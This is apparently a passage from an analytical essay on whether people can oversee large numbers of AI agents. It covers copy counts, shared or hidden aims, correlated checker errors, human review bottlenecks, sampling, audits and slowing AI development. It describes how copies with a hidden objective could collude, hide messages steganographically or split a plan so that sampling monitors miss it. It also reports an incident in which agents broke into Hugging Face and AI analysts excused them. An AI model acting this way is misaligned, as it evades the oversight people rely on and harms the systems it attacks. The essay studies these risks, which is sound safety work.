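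Finnveden's own estimate was about 500,000 copies. He imagined a developer training a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of 2023, which together performed about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. He assumed 20 tokens of training data for each weight, a ratio that researchers at DeepMind had recommended, and he doubled the computation counted per token to allow for chips that are idle half the time. On these assumptions, the developer could train a model with 11 trillion weights. The same chips could then run it at 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies running at 50 tokens a second each.

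The two estimates differ because Finnveden assumed a much bigger training run. His model has 11 trillion weights and trains on 20 tokens per weight, or 220 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as in the example above. The run also lasts about four times as long. He acknowledged that his figure of a quarter of the world's chips was probably too high, since many of them have too little memory for a model of that size. He also doubted whether anyone could divide up work well enough to keep so many copies usefully busy.

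Companies already run almost this many agents. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on its own use of its model Claude. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the same number and calls the platform the most used one, so there are others.

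The figure of 30,000 shows that a single company can have tens of thousands of agents at work at once. It is not a direct test of the calculation, because it includes agents that are waiting for a program to finish and so are writing no tokens, and it leaves out all the copies that serve Anthropic's customers.

### What large numbers mean for a supervisor

Finnveden drew a hopeful conclusion from his estimate of 23 million tokens a second. That figure is far larger than the number of human AI researchers at work, who each produce one second of thought per second. He concluded that AI systems could therefore contribute more to research than people do, even while an average token was worth much less than a second of a researcher's thinking. They would do this by reasoning in long chains, splitting a job into many small parts, or generating a huge number of possible solutions and choosing the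 best.

If that is right, premise 2 becomes true before premise 3 does, and people would face a problem of quantity without much of a capability gap. A person could follow any single step a mediocre system took, because the step would rarely contain a leap that a person could not have made. When a group of such systems produced a good suggestion, there would usually be an explanation that people could understand, since the group must have reached it through such steps.

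Finnveden also described how this could fail. Systems may be far better than people at some subjects while remaining worse at others, and people would then struggle to follow their reasoning in the subjects where the systems are better. Developers might also train a group of copies on its joint results. The copies could then learn to communicate in strings of numbers that people cannot read, or to hide messages in ordinary English (steganography). He thought the expense of running large groups would limit this kind of training.

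Developments since 2023 have somewhat weakened the hope. Companies now routinely train models on the final results of long chains of reasoning, so the training no longer rewards each step for making sense to a reader. But people can still often check a single agent's work one step at a time, which would be impossible if every token contained an idea beyond human understanding.

### Why twice the copies is less than twice the progress

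A company that doubles its copies of a model gets twice as many tokens but usually less than twice the progress. Extra copies, like extra speed, do not shorten the wait for an experiment or an earlier step in the work to finish. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's example that even an AI system that improves itself could not find out early what a drug does over decades of use.

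Copies also repeat each other's work. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and two hundred have an 87% chance. The second hundred therefore add less than half as much to the chance of success as the first. Real copies are likely to do worse, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to have the same ideas and may all overlook the same approach.

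Somebody must then pick out the attempts that worked. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. More copies writing code would just add to the backlog, unless the company also had AI do the reviewing.

Estimates of the combined effect differ widely. Anthropic has said that its AI tools would have to raise productivity about ten times as much as they do now to double its overall progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes this to mean that employees would have to work about 40 times faster, but he guesses that about five times faster would be enough.

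A rough way to compare these figures is to assume that progress grows as a fixed power of labour. Greenblatt's guess makes the power about 0.43, so doubling the labour would speed up progress by about 35%. With the factor of 40, the power is about 0.19 and the gain is about 14%. Both gains assume that the existing workers become faster. Adding more workers should help less, because they have to divide the job and wait for each other.

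The gains nevertheless seem large. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, agrees that eight times the code is not eight times the research. He tried several standard economic models, and under all of them coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

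METR then investigated the company from inside. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. It observed no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

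A doubling is a modest return on tens of thousands of agents, which is consistent with the view that each extra copy adds less than the one before. But it counts against the idea that the returns have already fallen to almost nothing. Outsiders cannot judge how long the acceleration might last, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

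### Same weights, different aims

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, assumes that copies of a model with the same weights have the same aims. He says that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three of their smartest AI systems, "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything, and their values direct all of it.

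Copies of a model can have different aims even though their weights are identical. Two copies given the same input have the same probability of producing any given output, but copies at work hardly ever have the same input. Each has its own instructions, its own role and a growing record of what it has read and done, all of which strongly affect what it tries to do. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, one copy will try to lower the price and the other will try to raise it, even though both are working as they should.

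Copies can also come into conflict when their instructions are identical, because an instruction like "Finish my task" refers to a different task for each copy. If two copies on a shared cluster are each told to complete their own experiment by morning, and there are only enough chips for one experiment, they will compete for the chips.

Philosophers call aims like these agent-relative, because success depends on whose aim it is. An agent-neutral aim, such as "this program should have no security holes", describes the same state of the world whichever copy pursues it. A thousand copies with that aim have no reason to compete for chips, since none of them minds which copy finds the holes. Bostrom's copy clan needs agent-neutral aims, or at least separate aims that do not conflict.

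In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman considered how copies of an emulated brain might come to cooperate even if they did not at first. The copies would begin to diverge as soon as they had different experiences, but he argued that competition could favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

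The argument does not apply directly to language models. An emulated brain would start with a human's concern for itself, which a language model may lack, and language models do not reproduce on their own. But developers choose which versions to keep. A company that sells teams of agents will prefer a version whose copies hand over their work and give up resources when another copy needs them more. It may also reward the copies for what the team achieves, which is a direct way to give them a common aim.

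Oversight depends heavily on whether a copy's aim comes from its instructions or its weights. If it comes from the instructions, a developer can tell one copy to write a program and another to look for faults in it, and the second has no motive to be lenient. People who study scheming worry about the case where training has left a hidden objective in the weights. Every copy then has that objective whatever its instructions say, including the one acting as overseer.

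Even a hidden objective would unite the copies only if it were agent-neutral, meaning that they all wanted the same outcome. A copy that secretly wanted to keep itself running might report another copy to gain favour with the developers, whereas one that wanted future models to have its values would have good reason to protect any other copy working towards that end. Copies with this shared aim might not need to communicate, because each could predict the other's actions by considering what it would do itself.

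Kokotajlo's "10 minds" therefore describes the values in a model's weights well, but it is a poor description of what copies do on instruction. He is right that copying concentrates the risk. In a company that hires 30,000 people, some may be dishonest, but others will probably report them. If a training run produces a model that tends to exaggerate its results, all 30,000 agents running it share the tendency, and a developer cannot count on any of them to object.

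In a group of AI agents, some may act together while others do not. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack. One incident is not enough to tell whether agents act together because they share weights or because they have similar instructions. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model conflicting instructions and comparing them with unrelated models in the same roles. If the copies colluded more often, their shared weights would be the likely cause.

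### When checkers make the same mistakes

Overseers can fail together without sharing an aim, simply because they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI checkers inspect a program and each of them misses 10% of the faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. If they always miss the same faults, the three together miss 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Out of 10,000 faults, 10 would get through in one case and 1,000 in the other.

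Real checkers' errors are probably partly correlated. Suppose that some faults are invisible to all three checkers, that each checker misses the remaining faults independently, and that each misses 10% of all faults in total.

| Faults that no checker can see | Missed by one checker, per 10,000 | Missed by all three, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% of all faults | 1,000 | 107 |
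| 5% of all faults | 1,000 | 501 |
| 10% of all faults | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A small shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of using several checkers. If only 1% of faults are invisible to every checker, ten times as many faults get through as when the checkers' errors are independent. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would hardly help, because nearly all the faults that still get through are the invisible ones.

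Copies of one model can give different results when they check the same work, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Running the same model several times therefore catches errors that a single copy happens to miss, but it does little about errors that the model consistently misses. Using models from different companies helps with those only if the models make different mistakes.

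Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether they do. Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, which makes 82% in all. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

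$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy.

Goel and colleagues improved on this measure in two ways with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. CAPA counts two models as agreeing only if they choose the same answer, whereas error consistency also counts different wrong answers as agreement. It also takes account of how confident each model is in every option, so a model that barely prefers an answer counts differently from one that is almost certain of it. CAPA is 0 if two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and its maximum is 1.

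For example, take two models that are each completely confident in every answer and right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both choose the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.42$$

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held in each category of question and was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty does not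 seem to explain the trend. Using a different network design, Mamba, may not be enough to avoid the trend.

The models came from competing developers, so a checker from another company is less independent than it appears. The study did not measure copies of a single model, but their errors would probably be even more alike.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key, so each judge had to rely on its own knowledge. The judges' marks correlated with CAPA similarity at 0.84 on average, partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

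In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's answers. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

The judges could behave like this without any loyalty to related models. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will accept that model's wrong answer. A person relying on the judge would be misled much as if the two models had conspired. Instructing the judge to be impartial would not help, because it is already grading impartially against its own wrong answer.

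Differences between models can be useful in training too. In weak-to-strong supervision, a developer trains a stronger model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, 3.3 percentage points higher than that of the weaker models that supervised them. They gained most on tasks where the two models' errors had been least alike, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two.

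Some of the improvement seems to have come from things that only the weaker model, the supervisor, knew. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the stronger model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. When trained on the supervisor's judgements instead, the stronger model answered 42% of these correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor passed on, although the stronger model could have got some right by luck on questions with only a few possible answers.

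The study has several limits as evidence about oversight. All the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and picking a wrong option is a different kind of mistake from overlooking a security hole in a long program. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the trend, because capable models that agree on the right answer to a wrongly marked question will appear to share a mistake. The findings on judging and training are correlations. Goel and colleagues say that establishing a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which is an unsolved problem.

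Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish their models' answers to individual questions, so that anyone choosing a set of checkers can measure how much the checkers' errors overlap. A developer could also give the checkers different evidence, for instance by having one read a program while another runs it, or add a conventional testing tool that is not a language model. Such a tool also misses many errors, but for different reasons than a language model does. In the study, though, the less accurate models were also less alike, so a developer who picks checkers that make different errors may have to accept more errors overall.

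None of these measurements would reveal a hidden objective, because they measure how often models fail together when all of them are presumably trying to answer correctly. Copies that shared a hidden objective could answer every test question normally and catch ordinary faults at the usual rate, yet let through the faults that served that objective. Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults in testing might all miss every fault of that kind.

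## How much people can check, and whether machines could be slowed

AI checkers can share blind spots, and perhaps even a hidden objective, so people have good reason to do the checking themselves if they can. Premise 4 is that they cannot. A rough calculation can test the part of this premise about speed and number, because that part concerns amounts of text and hours of work.

### Reading everything

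Suppose that a thousand agents each write 50 tokens a second, day and night. In one day they write

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 86{,}400 = 4.32\ \text{billion tokens}$$

or about 3.2 billion words. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through 115,200 words. Keeping up with the agents would therefore take about 28,000 full-time readers, 28 for every agent, and none of them would get a weekend.

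This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that the agents never stop writing. Real agents also read files and wait for programs to finish, and much of what they write is reasoning or drafts that they later discard. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which 64 copies of Claude together wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at their peak, or about 20 lines per copy. If a line contains ten tokens, each copy wrote a little over three tokens of code a second, less than a tenth of the assumed 50.

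Reading only the code saves a supervisor less time than this suggests, because checking a line of code takes longer than reading a few words of prose. A thousand agents working at that peak pace all day would write 28.8 million lines. A reader who spends five seconds on each line can check 5,760 lines in eight hours, so checking them all would still take 5,000 readers. A company could hire five readers for each agent, but probably none would.

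### Reading a sample

A supervisor who can't read everything can read a random sample. Reading 1% of the transcripts (the records of what each agent wrote and did) would reduce the 28,000 readers to about 280. What they find depends on how many bad transcripts there are. If there is only one, they have a 1% chance of reading it. If there are a hundred, the chance that they read at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

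or 63%. With five hundred bad transcripts, it is over 99%.

Sampling is therefore a good way to find habits. If a model exaggerates its results in one transcript out of a hundred, 300 randomly chosen transcripts will include at least one example about 95% of the time, whether the agents wrote a hundred thousand transcripts or ten million. Copies of a model share weights, which makes them risky as checkers of each other but helps here, because a fault in the weights will probably show up in many transcripts.

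Sampling is a bad way to find something that happens once. A supervisor who reads 1% of the transcripts will miss a single act of sabotage 99 times out of 100, and even when the sample includes it, the damage may already be done.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad transcripts falls from 63% to 39%. If copies with a shared aim divide a plan among themselves, readers may find nothing even when their sample includes every part of it.

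Supervisors can improve on random sampling by reading more where more is at stake. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a company should monitor an agent that checks loan applications far more closely than one that summarises meetings. It gives the example of Anthropic's automatic filters for forbidden outputs, which originally added 23% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flagged.

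Someone still has to review the alerts. Suppose that ten out of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and that a filter catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real, so they have to dismiss about 111 harmless transcripts for every bad one they find. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security teams watching company networks already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They say that 71% of these workers suffer from burnout, and that the teams routinely miss important signals.

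### How well people review

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are bad at this kind of work. She was writing about factories and aircraft, where operators watched automatic systems and took over if something went wrong. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

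Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over, because they get less practice, and they know less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly in an emergency has no time for that.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Many agents ask their users for permission before they act, and users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop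 in which developers train models on the judgements of these worn-down overseers, and the models learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from what users say about themselves. It makes a good case that people supervise agents badly under present conditions, but it does not conclude that good supervision is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in use.

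Code review offers firmer evidence, because software companies keep records of it. To change a program, a programmer submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months.

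The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if people have limited careful attention and respond to extra work by approving it.

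Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same or fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. Perhaps AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps the lost human comments had not prevented many faults. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a well-hidden backdoor, because developers undo a change only if they know something is wrong with it.

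For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) conducted 24 interviews and surveyed 2,590 reviewers at a large multinational software company. Since programmers began writing code with AI, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Nearly half said they now more often did reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee complained that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

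Reviewers who used AI to help them had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, probably because people turn to AI when they have too much to review. Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviews better and faster. It may well have helped each of them, but not enough to offset the extra code.

Public software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for code with traces of AI use and to 46% for other code. The second group probably includes a lot of AI-written code too, because programmers often leave no trace of using AI. Fewer comments could mean that the code had fewer faults, but it is unlikely to have improved so much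 just as reviewers had much more of it to read.

All of this shows what people do when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. It does not rule out that they could have done better with more colleagues and more time. The company that He and colleagues studied could have required its engineers to wait for a proper human review, but its target would then have been much harder to reach.

### Tests in place of reading

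People can also check a program without reading it, by running it to see whether it does what it should. Jarred Sumner relied heavily on this in the project mentioned above. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used about 50 automated workflows to convert its 535,496 lines to Rust. The work took 11 days, and he estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

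The new version added more than a million lines. One person would need 1,400 hours to read them, the same as for Aschenbrenner's million lines, and 11 days contain only 264 hours. Sumner read some of the output but relied mostly on three other checks. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many mistakes in how a program handles memory. Bun also had a test suite with about a million assertions, each checking that the program does one particular thing correctly. Finally, at least two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. When Sumner found a fault, he usually changed the workflow that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

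Tests could replace so much reading here because the old version of Bun already defined what the new one should do. The test suite existed before the conversion, and it worked for both versions because it was written in neither Zig nor Rust. Few projects have such a clear standard. A team trying to find out why a model deceives its users, for example, has no earlier answer to check its own against.

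Even a million assertions did not catch every bug. The team had run its tests on every change to the old version, and Bun still had memory leaks and crashes, which were Sumner's reason for the conversion. In the new version, one of the AI reviewers found code that compiled without errors and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Tests are weaker still against a deliberate backdoor, because whoever hides one can make it respond only to an input that no test includes.

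The Bun example therefore supports the claim that one person can be responsible for far more code than he can read, but Sumner needed AI reviewers as well as tests. It is also a favourable example, and the account comes from Sumner himself, who works for Anthropic. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used.

### An investigation too large to read

After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had to work out the actions of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and gathered about 1,300 transcripts, with roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. They analysed the material with AI, using $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

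If a typical novel has 90,000 words, the transcripts contained about 900 million words. One person would need about 7,800 working days, or 30 years, to read them. 1,300 people could have read one transcript each in the same six days, but each reader would have known almost nothing beyond one agent's story. Somebody would still have had to work out how the stories fitted together, which gets harder with more readers. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the amount of data made the incident impossible to understand, "especially in aggregate", without heavy reliance on AI tools.

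The AI analysts were unreliable. They sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating and excused the agents' conduct. In one case, according to Albergotti, a second AI analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents under investigation had approved the behaviour. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the analysts also missed evidence and were sometimes confidently wrong.

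Greenblatt adds that the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were investigating. The analysts' leniency fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, but nobody has shown that similarity caused it. The human investigators noticed at least some of the errors, so people could still check part of the analysis. They cannot know how many errors they missed without reading the transcripts.

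### The case for slowing the machines

People choose how many agents to run, how fast to run them and how long to wait before acting on their work, although the calculations so far have taken the agents' number and speed as given. If nobody can supervise a thousand agents working at full speed, a developer could run fewer or slower ones instead of finding a faster supervisor. On this view, premise 4 describes a decision that companies have made and could change.

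Bainbridge wrote that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and "at a rate, which the operator can follow", even if that is less efficient. For processes that can fail within seconds, she thought an automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Engineers accept limits like this in other dangerous industries, and anyone arguing for AI overseers has to explain why AI should be different.

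The table shows how much each restriction would reduce the work of reading everything. Agents limited to reading speed write 4 words a second, or about 5 tokens.

| Agents | Speed of each | Hours a day | Words a day | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 tokens a second | 24 | 3.2 billion | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | Reading speed | 24 | 350 million | 3,000 |
| 10 | 50 tokens a second | 24 | 32 million | 280 |
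| 10 | Reading speed | 24 | 3.5 million | 30 |
| 10 | Reading speed | 8 | 1.2 million | 10 |

Even if a company slows an agent to the speed at which a person can read its work, it still needs three full-time readers if the agent works around the clock. For one person to be able to follow each agent, the company must also limit the agent's hours.

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" and that even a group of people couldn't manage more. He offers no measurements to support this, and the right number must depend on what the agents are doing. It is also unclear why more people couldn't supervise more agents. If one person can follow ten, 3,000 people could follow the roughly 30,000 that Anthropic had running in August. The better reason for a cap is that agents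 can affect each other, so supervisors who each understand their own ten may still miss what the whole group is doing.

A cap on the number of agents would also be easy to get around, because a developer could give one agent the work of ten and run it ten times faster. A limit on total tokens or computing power would be harder to evade.

**Comprehension audits.** A company could let its AI agents work as fast as its staff can understand the results, instead of choosing a speed in advance. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing this understanding with independent auditors embedded in the company. The auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer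 questions. Between them, they would have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and why they made the main decisions, and show that they understood this when they approved it.

If they fail, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on their work, even for internal use, until they can show that they understand the work. A department that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a bad result, since that would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

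The audits rely on the same arithmetic as sampling. If staff would fail on a quarter of the company's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because

$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 0.99$$

If they would fail on only 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The number of audits needed does not grow with the amount of code, so a company could run a hundred times as many agents without needing more audits to find out whether its staff had lost track.

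No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards need testing. Under these standards, staff do not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands them well enough. This is a fair rule for an examination, but a team can pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does, which is much of what alignment researchers want to find out.

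**Automatic halts.** In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes while automated programs traded at high speed. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, but the safeguard only had to detect that prices were moving dangerously.

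Simple automatic rules count against premise 6, that only other AI systems can keep up. A rule can act as fast as the machine it stops, and it has no aims that might turn it against the people who use it. For example, a developer could automatically halt a group of agents that spent too much, sent too many messages or tried to reach a forbidden part of a network.

But a simple rule, like the Etzionis' circuit breaker, needs something simple to measure, and nobody has a simple way to measure deception. The 2010 pause also covered only part of the market. Some individual shares kept falling, and a few briefly traded for a cent. After any halt, people have to decide whether it is safe to start again. If they want to understand what went wrong first, they may have to use AI analysts they can't fully trust, as the investigators did after the Hugging Face incident.

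**A slower frontier.** The measures above limit agents that companies already have. Developers could also take longer to build more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in 2026, as did AI company employees in a letter. Bodkin and colleagues report that Amodei sees AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason for faster progress, and that his proposals include checkpoints tied to what models can do. They describe a proposal by the forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable. It would also require companies to wait a set time before using a new model for AI research.

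Slowing frontier AI development is the best answer to the claim that human researchers will not have enough time to solve alignment. If governments or companies could stretch Aschenbrenner's year of rapid progress to ten years, people could study each new model before building the next, and human scientists might do much of the work he wanted to give to millions of AI copies. His only remaining argument would be that the problem is beyond people's abilities.

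### Cost and competition

Slowing agents to reading speed slows projects by less than the ninefold difference in speed suggests, because agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments. In the earlier five-day project, the experiment takes one day to run. At 50 tokens a second, a model works about 19 times as fast as a typist and finishes the project in about 1.2 days. At reading speed, it works about twice as fast as a typist and finishes in three days. The slower model is still useful, but a competitor without a speed limit would finish five projects in the time the slower company took to finish two.

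This makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Bodkin and colleagues expect competition to tempt AI companies to weaken their audits over time, and they think the strongest protection is rules that bind all the competitors. A study by He and colleagues suggests that the pressure can also come from inside a company. The chief technology officer's target counted completed pull requests, so managers' figures showed progress even as human review declined. A company that wants to keep human review has to measure that too.

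Companies sometimes accept delays. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its work on more advanced models after the Hugging Face incident to improve its safeguards. But a pause after an embarrassing failure is much easier to justify than years of restraint when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could help enforce a common limit, although neither company has agreed to let them test whether its staff understand the work.

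A common limit would also need a way to catch violators. Large AI projects need a lot of computing power, which makes them harder to hide than most research. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be hard to cover. Bodkin and colleagues accept this gap because they expect the greatest danger to come from the companies with the most computing power.

### What slowing leaves unsolved

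Speed limits and caps do not close the gap in capability between an AI and its human supervisor. If an agent took a whole day to write the fifty-line program that no person understands, a supervisor could read every line as it appeared and still not know whether the program was safe. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, arguing that when engineers use a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, it is impossible for a human monitor to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

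Limits on volume might even widen the gap. A developer that can use only so many tokens a day will want each token to accomplish more, and may train its models to reason in fewer words. People would then have less to read but might find it harder to follow.

Extra time helps when the gap in ability between people and AI is small. A researcher may need a month to understand a proof that an AI system wrote in an hour, and slowing the system gives her that month. How much extra time helps depends on whether people can learn what they are missing. Aschenbrenner's first graders could eventually study for a doctorate, but some ideas may be impossible for humans to understand, however long they study.

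Slowing AI development would delay a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check, but only a permanent limit on capability would prevent it. If developers eventually build systems more capable than people, overseers will need a way to judge work they could not have done themselves, no matter how much time they have to read it.

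## AI systems that help people judge other AI systems

Even if people can't judge such work alone, they may be able to with help. On the weakest of the three conclusions, AI systems point out faults, argue opposing sides or answer questions about parts of the work, and a person still decides whether to accept it. This is useful only if people make better decisions with the help than without it.

### Checking and producing

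Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes that methods for improving human supervision usually exploit a special feature of a problem, such as being easier to check than to solve, or being something people can divide into parts.

Mathematical proofs can be easier to check than to find. In 1903 Frank Cole proved that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not prime by giving two numbers that multiply to make it, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding them, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an hour. In a longer proof, each line has to follow from earlier lines by an accepted rule. A reader who knows the rules can check each line without knowing how the author thought of it, and one bad line is enough to reject the proof.

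A research plan may be nearly as hard to check as to write. Suppose an AI system proposes an experiment to test whether a training method makes models more honest. A reader could agree with every sentence and still not notice that the plan lacks a comparison group, or that the models had seen the test questions in training. Spotting these flaws takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good plan.

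*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models can do this kind of checking. The researchers took experiment designs from published machine learning papers, planted a realistic flaw in each and tested whether models could detect it. To confirm that the flaws were real, human reviewers compared the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one or answered "Unclear". After learning what the flaw was, they could rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. These judgments are less clear-cut than checking Cole's multiplication, which would not require an "ambiguous" option. A real supervisor would also not have a sound version of the plan for comparison.

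### Critiques

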